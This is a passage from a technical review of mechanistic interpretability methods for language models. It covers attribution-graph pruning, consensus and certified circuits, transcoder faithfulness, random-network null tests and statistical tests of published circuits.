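Suppose the answer receives 3 units from a feature and 1 from an error node, while the feature receives 2 units from a token and 2 from a second error node. After rescaling, the edges into the answer are 0.75 and 0.25, and those into the feature are both 0.5. The feature's influence is 0.75, the token's is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, the first error node's is 0.25, and the second's is 0.375.

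By default, the method keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts from the prompt's tokens and not from error nodes, which is 0.375 in the example. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym at four thresholds:

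| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The larger sets of nodes contain the smaller ones, so these graphs don't contradict each other. But an analyst who uses the default threshold doesn't see 181 of the nodes that the loosest one would keep.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues describe several limits that no threshold can remove. Because their method freezes attention, a graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the central step, in which the model searches for the word that had followed "Aunt". The copying circuits in the Pythia models rely on the same kind of search,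 so an attribution graph would explain little about them.

Error nodes can also hide important parts of the computation. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, which can leave out part of the explanation, since a model may answer a question only because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

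Individual features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes", which adds another subjective choice to the analysis.

The researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer respond as predicted. Attention stays frozen in these tests too, so the direct effects are almost certain to appear, and the effects further along a path are more informative. The tests are also coarse, because the researchers usually change a whole supernode and report the range of layers where the change has the most effect. They often have to push features well below zero to alter the answer.

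More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers disturbed the copy and the original model in the same way, their responses were similar one layer later and then increasingly diverged. The researchers conclude that the graphs provide hypotheses to test. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its main focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

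### One graph, many thresholds

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes a way to find out which edges depend on the pruning thresholds. The method builds one attribution graph, prunes it under many settings and gives each edge a stability score:

stability = number of settings that keep the edge / number of settings

Edges that survive every setting form the core, also called the consensus circuit. Edges that survive at least half the settings, but not all, are contingent, and the rest are noise. Pruning takes little computation compared with building the graph, so the procedure adds only 5.5% to the running time.

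In the following invented example, four edges each start from a different feature. An edge survives pruning if the edge and its feature each meet a minimum influence score. The real method uses cumulative thresholds instead of these simple minimums.

- Setting 1 is strict about features: feature at least 0.6, edge at least 0.1.
- Setting 2 is strict about edges: feature at least 0.1, edge at least 0.5.
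- Setting 3 is moderate about both: feature at least 0.25, edge at least 0.15.

| Edge | Feature's score | Edge's score | Settings that keep it | Stability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | core |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1, 3 | 0.67 | contingent |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2, 3 | 0.67 | contingent |
| D | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.33 | noise |

The three circuits are {A, B, D}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. Their consensus is {A}, which no single setting produced.

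The analyst could also tighten or loosen both thresholds together. A strict setting of 0.6 for features and 0.5 for edges keeps {A}, the moderate setting keeps {A, B, C}, and a loose setting of 0.1 for both keeps all four. These circuits are nested, with each containing the one before it. Their consensus is again {A}, but this is just the strictest circuit, unaffected by the other two settings. With three nested settings, Parekh found that the consensus was identical to a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh therefore recommends crossing the thresholds, so that some settings are strict about nodes and others about edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single circuit on only eight of the Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

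Crossing the feature and edge thresholds may add less than this suggests. In the example, both sets of settings give {A}, because an edge that passes every setting must pass the strictest feature threshold and the strictest edge threshold. An analyst could get the same circuit without an ensemble by applying those two thresholds together. In real graphs the match may be inexact, because removing nodes changes the scores of the remaining edges. Comparing the consensus circuit with the circuit from this one strict setting would show how much the other settings contribute.

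The nine crossed settings gave circuits with a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. But Parekh chose settings that would prune different parts of the graph, so these figures don't measure how much analysts using more typical thresholds would disagree.

Parekh also reports that the core is about 40 times smaller than the union, which contains every edge that any setting kept. This ratio matches a run with three nested settings, where the core had 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union. With nested settings, the core is the strictest circuit and the union is the loosest, so the ratio only reflects how far apart those two thresholds are.

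### Influence is not a causal effect

To show that the small core still explains a lot, Parekh measures influence retained:

influence retained = sum of |weight| over kept edges / sum of |weight| over all edges

With nine crossed settings, the average was 0.81 for Gemma and 0.89 for Llama. Parekh notes that this is a structural measure, not a causal one. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a feature has incoming edges of +3, −3 and +1, and pruning drops the +1 edge. The remaining edges retain 6/7, or 86%, of the total absolute influence, but they cancel, so the feature's whole net input came from the dropped edge.

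Influence retained also counts a heavy edge in full even if it leads to a feature that hardly affects the answer. This may be why the core did not always retain more influence than an equal number of random edges from the union. It did so on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts with five crossed settings, and on 37 with nine. Parekh also reports that the core's KL divergence was 400 times lower than that of a circuit of the union's most influential edges. But this divergence compares how influence is divided among possible answers within the graph, so it doesn't test the model's predictions either.

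Stability across thresholds mostly measures influence, because the thresholds remove the least influential parts of the graph first. As expected, edges that survived all 25 settings in a grid had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one. In a separate analysis, stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the estimated effect of ablation.

The best causal evidence comes from activation patching. For 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer:

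| Nodes patched | Shift towards the other answer | Share of the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes in the union (the "oracle") | 34.2 | 100% |
| Core | 19.4 | 57% |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 | 20% |
| Same number, matched on influence | 1.6 | 5% |

The core's nodes clearly matter to the output. Surprisingly, nodes matched on influence did worse than random ones. If the matching was close, influence is a poor guide to causal effect. But close matches may have been scarce if the core already contained the most influential nodes. The test also patches nodes, while stability describes edges, so the result doesn't show that the core's edges are correct.

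Testing features one by one is difficult too. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) patched single transcoder features in the same two models, swapping their activations between two prompts. On average, about 5,190 features were active on a Gemma prompt, counting each token separately, and only 185 had any effect on the output. For Llama, the figures were 4,188 and 255. The researchers attribute this to redundancy and to other features compensating for the change. Some features may also have had the same activation on both prompts, so swapping would change nothing.

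Features that have no measurable effect when patched alone can still matter together. On the IOI task in Llama, the researchers built circuits of 800 features. When they ranked features by the effect of patching each one alone, the circuit had a KL divergence of 1.13 from the model, even though it had more than enough room for every feature with a measurable effect. When they ranked features by gradients instead, the divergence fell to 0.22. The improvement must come largely from features that seemed irrelevant when patched alone. Finding no effect from patching a single feature is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't belong in the graph.

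### Errors that every setting shares

All of Parekh's settings prune the same graph, which comes from a single transcoder. If the transcoder misrepresents the model, every setting starts from the same flawed graph, so an incorrect edge can have a stability of 1.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows such a mistake in a toy network with a known circuit. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, with the XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs using only first-layer features, so its graph connects the inputs directly to the answer and skips the intermediate XOR results. The training penalty encourages this because it rises less when an already active feature writes to a later layer than when another feature activates there. Since the graph contains no edge from the XOR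 results to the answer, no pruning threshold can recover one.

The toy result doesn't show how often this happens in large models, but Ameisen and colleagues recognise the risk in their own graphs. They compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, whose features write only to their own layer, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in layer 1. It also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the model really works that way, the simpler cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism. A 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, also constructs cases in which a transcoder matches a model's activations but computes them differently.

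Smaller design choices also affect the graphs. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base that differed mainly in how they decide which features are active. One uses JumpReLU, and the other three are versions of TopK. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each of the 36 layers, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features across a whole training batch and later switches to fixed thresholds. The researchers scored unpruned graphs for the same 100 prompts:

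| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The completeness score varies by only 0.013, and the replacement score by 0.040. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute that high score to its larger number of active features. A high score can therefore come from having more active features as well as from describing the model better.

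Transcoder designs with similar scores can produce different graphs because they place their features in different layers. In the last layer, Per-Layer TopK has ten active features per token, while Cross-Layer TopK averages 0.9 and relies on features from earlier layers to predict that layer's output. An analyst using Per-Layer TopK could therefore find many late steps in a computation that Cross-Layer TopK assigns to earlier layers. Retraining a transcoder with another seed may also change the graph, since retraining SAEs this way changes their features. Comparing the cores from two separately trained transcoders could reveal these differences, but adding more thresholds can't.

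## Tests against chance, stability guarantees and audits

Researchers have also looked for checks that can catch errors shared by every run of an analysis. The simplest is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysts had not corrected for the large number of comparisons they made, so some gave positive results by chance.

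Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that their own field has a similar problem. They call a result a dead salmon when a method returns an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Randomising a network's weights, as in the tests of saliency maps, produces such a system. Their test has three steps:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record how well its explanation fits, for example a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
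2. Randomise the network B times and run the same method on each version.
3. Count the random versions on which the explanation fits at least as well.

The p-value is then

p = (count + 1) / (B + 1)

If an analyst uses 99 random networks and three score at least as well as the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding 1 to both numbers controls the false positive rate however few random networks the analyst uses. But using fewer networks raises the lowest possible p, which is 0.05 with 19 random networks and 0.01 with 99.

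Testing many layers makes a false positive more likely, which was the problem in the salmon study. A simple correction divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, so with 12 layers each p-value has to be at most about 0.0042. Reaching that takes at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained network adds to it.

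The third experiment probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, using a control that randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer, and the final trained layers scored significantly higher than that. This shows that location is easier to recover after the trained layers than after random ones. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested what the whole network had learned, so an analyst has to report which parts were random.

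Beating random networks doesn't rule out non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and feed an OR gate. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's output for both inputs, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Forcing one part to 1 when X is 0 gives these outputs:

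| | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the model in both experiments. Here the analyst knows in advance which parts to force, but finding the interventions that distinguish the candidates in a large network is an unsolved problem.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

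Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several kinds of random copy. One kind replaced every weight with a random number but preserved the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared twice.

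To score a feature, a language model describes it based on the text that activates it. The model then uses the description to judge which token markings in a set of examples are right. In Pythia-6.9B, features from the trained and random networks had similar AUROC scores, while the control was near chance. The SAEs' reconstructions were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, however, features from the random networks scored lower.

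Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find anything extra in a trained network. An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

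That version prompted a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, in which several researchers accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, so many such features produce a high average score. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had run this control on a one-layer model in 2023. They also found many single-word features in the random version, but couldn't make much sense of the rest.

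This explains the scores well, but it doesn't make them evidence that a model has learned something. In the earlier control, description scores separated random from trained networks in a one-layer model, but Heap and colleagues found that the gap narrows as models grow, which makes that control less reassuring than it seemed.

Reconstruction scores have the same weakness. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained about as much of the variance in an untrained Pythia-70M as in the trained one. Text is full of regularities, and random layers can preserve them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser, but they don't say which effect explains the results in language models.

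A more demanding test would depend on facts the model learned in training, which a random network lacks. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes one in which researchers use features to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones that have frozen random parts, which tests whether training the SAE helps rather than whether training the model did.

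### Testing one circuit

Random networks test a method, while random circuits inside the same network can test a particular circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests and two more flexible ones. The strict tests are:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
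- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from them. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if its effect doesn't stand out from these.

The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two, including X-Proportion, came from Tracr models, whose workings are known. The others included the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

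| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" | Compiled | passed | passed | passed |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | Small transformer | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | Small transformer | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | failed | failed | failed |

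A circuit that always scores a tiny bit below the model would fail the equivalence test, because the test depends on how often the model scores higher, not on by how much. A circuit can also pass despite its errors if they go in opposite directions and balance out, as they can in an average faithfulness score. In both the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the data contain too little evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real failure.

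The minimality failures are more informative. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

In the flexible tests, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit does badly if it misses even one vital edge. If each edge has a 90% chance of being included, the chance of including 25 particular edges is 0.9²⁵, or 7%. The result is therefore expected if the published circuits contain the vital edges, whether or not they also contain useless ones.

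The other flexible test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing the same number of edges from elsewhere. It did for all four circuits from trained models. But for IOI and greater-than, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when the ablated edges carried values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit. They kept the original experimental settings for each circuit, so the test results could change with a different ablation.

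### Certified circuits

None of these tests shows whether another set of prompts would have produced the same circuit. The bootstrap can estimate this. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and try to prove that a limited change to the data can't alter the result. Their method works with any algorithm that turns a dataset into a circuit:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the data, deleting each example with probability d.
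2. Find a circuit from each subset.
3. For each component or edge, count the share of these circuits that include it.
4. Keep it if the share is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Reject it if the share that excludes it is reliably above τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

A consensus circuit also keeps only what recurs, but there the runs differ in their pruning thresholds and not in their data.

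The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

The formula follows from a short argument. Replacing r examples can affect only those subsets that contain at least one of them. A subset contains none of them with probability dʳ, so the edits can change at most a share 1 − dʳ of the votes. A part that starts with a share τ therefore keeps its majority as long as

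τ − (1 − dʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the formula. In the main image experiments, d is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. One edit can change at most 40% of the votes, which leaves at least 55%. Two edits can change 64%, which could leave only 31%, so r is 1.

Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit provably stays the same within this distance, with 99.9% confidence. Their proof shows only that each certified part keeps its majority. A part whose inclusion rate falls from 95% to 55% still has a majority, but a new run of the method would abstain on it and leave it out. A part just below the threshold could also rise above it. The list of certified parts can therefore change after a single edit, although no certified part can go from mostly included to mostly excluded.

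The guarantee also assumes that the model, the discovery algorithm and its settings stay fixed. It doesn't cover a change of ablation or metric, and it doesn't show that the circuit is right.

Larger guarantees need very small subsets. For greater-than in GPT-2 small, the researchers report a guarantee against 50 edits, with τ at 0.90 and d at 0.99. They had 100 prompts, so a subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets are empty. If empty subsets produced no votes, no edge could get more than about 63% of the votes, well below the 90% threshold. The procedure must therefore handle empty subsets in some other way, and the guarantee depends on how. For example, if it redraws them, the chance that a subset contains at least one of 50 edited prompts rises from 39% to 62%, which could overturn a 90% vote.

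The practical results are strong on the researchers' own measure. The table shows the best accuracy for circuits in ResNet-101, an image classifier, with the share of components in brackets. ImageNet-A contains photos chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and OOD-CV contains images of objects in unusual settings and poses.

| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
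| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |

However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. For example, they switched off everything outside the crocodile circuit and counted how often the classifier answered "crocodile" when shown crocodiles. A circuit that gave this answer for every image would score 100%. A circuit that scores 94% where the full model scores 7% doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the higher score comes from a bias towards its own class.

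This problem affects the language results less, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. On familiar prompts, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones used 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. The researchers tried nine combinations of τ and d for each task and reported the best, so some of this advantage may come from tuning.

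In the image experiments, a simple majority vote over the same subsets did better than an ordinary circuit but worse than a certified one. The strict threshold therefore provides a benefit beyond that of averaging. Certification also adds little computing time, because the researchers could store each image's scores and reuse them. Certifying a circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for finding an ordinary one.

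In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead start with a fixed circuit and prove that it stays faithful to the model when the input changes slightly, such as when every pixel of an image may vary within a small range. According to Anani and colleagues, this relies on exact verification software, which limits it to small models and simple image datasets such as MNIST. The two guarantees complement each other. A circuit could be faithful for every small change to an image even though a slightly different dataset would have led the analyst to another circuit, and a circuit that recurs for every similar dataset could be unfaithful each time.

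### Two explanations of the same networks

Some disagreements are about what the parts of a network do, and counting edges can't settle them. One of the clearest cases concerns small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6. The disputed networks worked mostly with permutations, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, they had to output the result of doing one after the other.

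Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In addition modulo 6, the number a can correspond to a rotation by 60a degrees. A network could rotate by a and then by b, and score each possible answer c by

score(c) = cos(60° × (a + b − c))

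This is highest when c is the right answer. The researchers derived a general version of this algorithm from theory, then looked for its traces in the networks' logits and weights and used ablations to confirm it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, started from individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are the equal-sized blocks you get when you divide a group using a smaller group inside it. In addition modulo 6, the even numbers and the odd numbers are two cosets, and grouping numbers by their remainder after division by 3 gives three more. To add 4 and 5, a network could work out that the answer is odd and divisible by 3, which leaves only 3.

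Both sides had evidence from weights and interventions, but they could still disagree because the two descriptions overlap mathematically. A neuron that responds to cosets can also look as if it belongs to a representation, so finding representations in the weights doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found further structure that connects the two accounts. They describe a neuron's weights as coming from a representation through a finite set of vectors that the group's elements permute. This set links the neuron to cosets.

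One study checked explanations of networks by turning them into proofs of accuracy. With 120 permutations there are 14,400 possible input pairs, so running them all measures a network's accuracy exactly. An explanation that captures how the weights work should allow a shorter calculation that still guarantees a minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, the calculation has to allow for the worst case, which weakens the guarantee. The study's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. Earlier explanations by themselves gave no useful guarantee.

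This is a harder test than matching a pattern in the weights, but it leaves more than half of the networks without a strong guarantee. Those networks may work differently, or the calculation may be too conservative for them. The method would also be difficult to apply to a language model, which has too many possible prompts to check and no simple formula for the right answer.

One review before publication may also not be enough, since in this case it took two further studies to find what the first explanation had missed. Lan and colleagues proposed in 2026 that review should be continuous. Some of that work would take little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that several kinds of null model need at most one extra run of the network, and that resampling can reuse stored activations. Reinterpreting the network is much harder, because it requires specialists and access to the original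 weights, data and code. Automated checks could rerun a circuit search whenever a better method appears, but in the group networks the disagreement was about what the neurons' activity meant, and resolving it took new mathematics.
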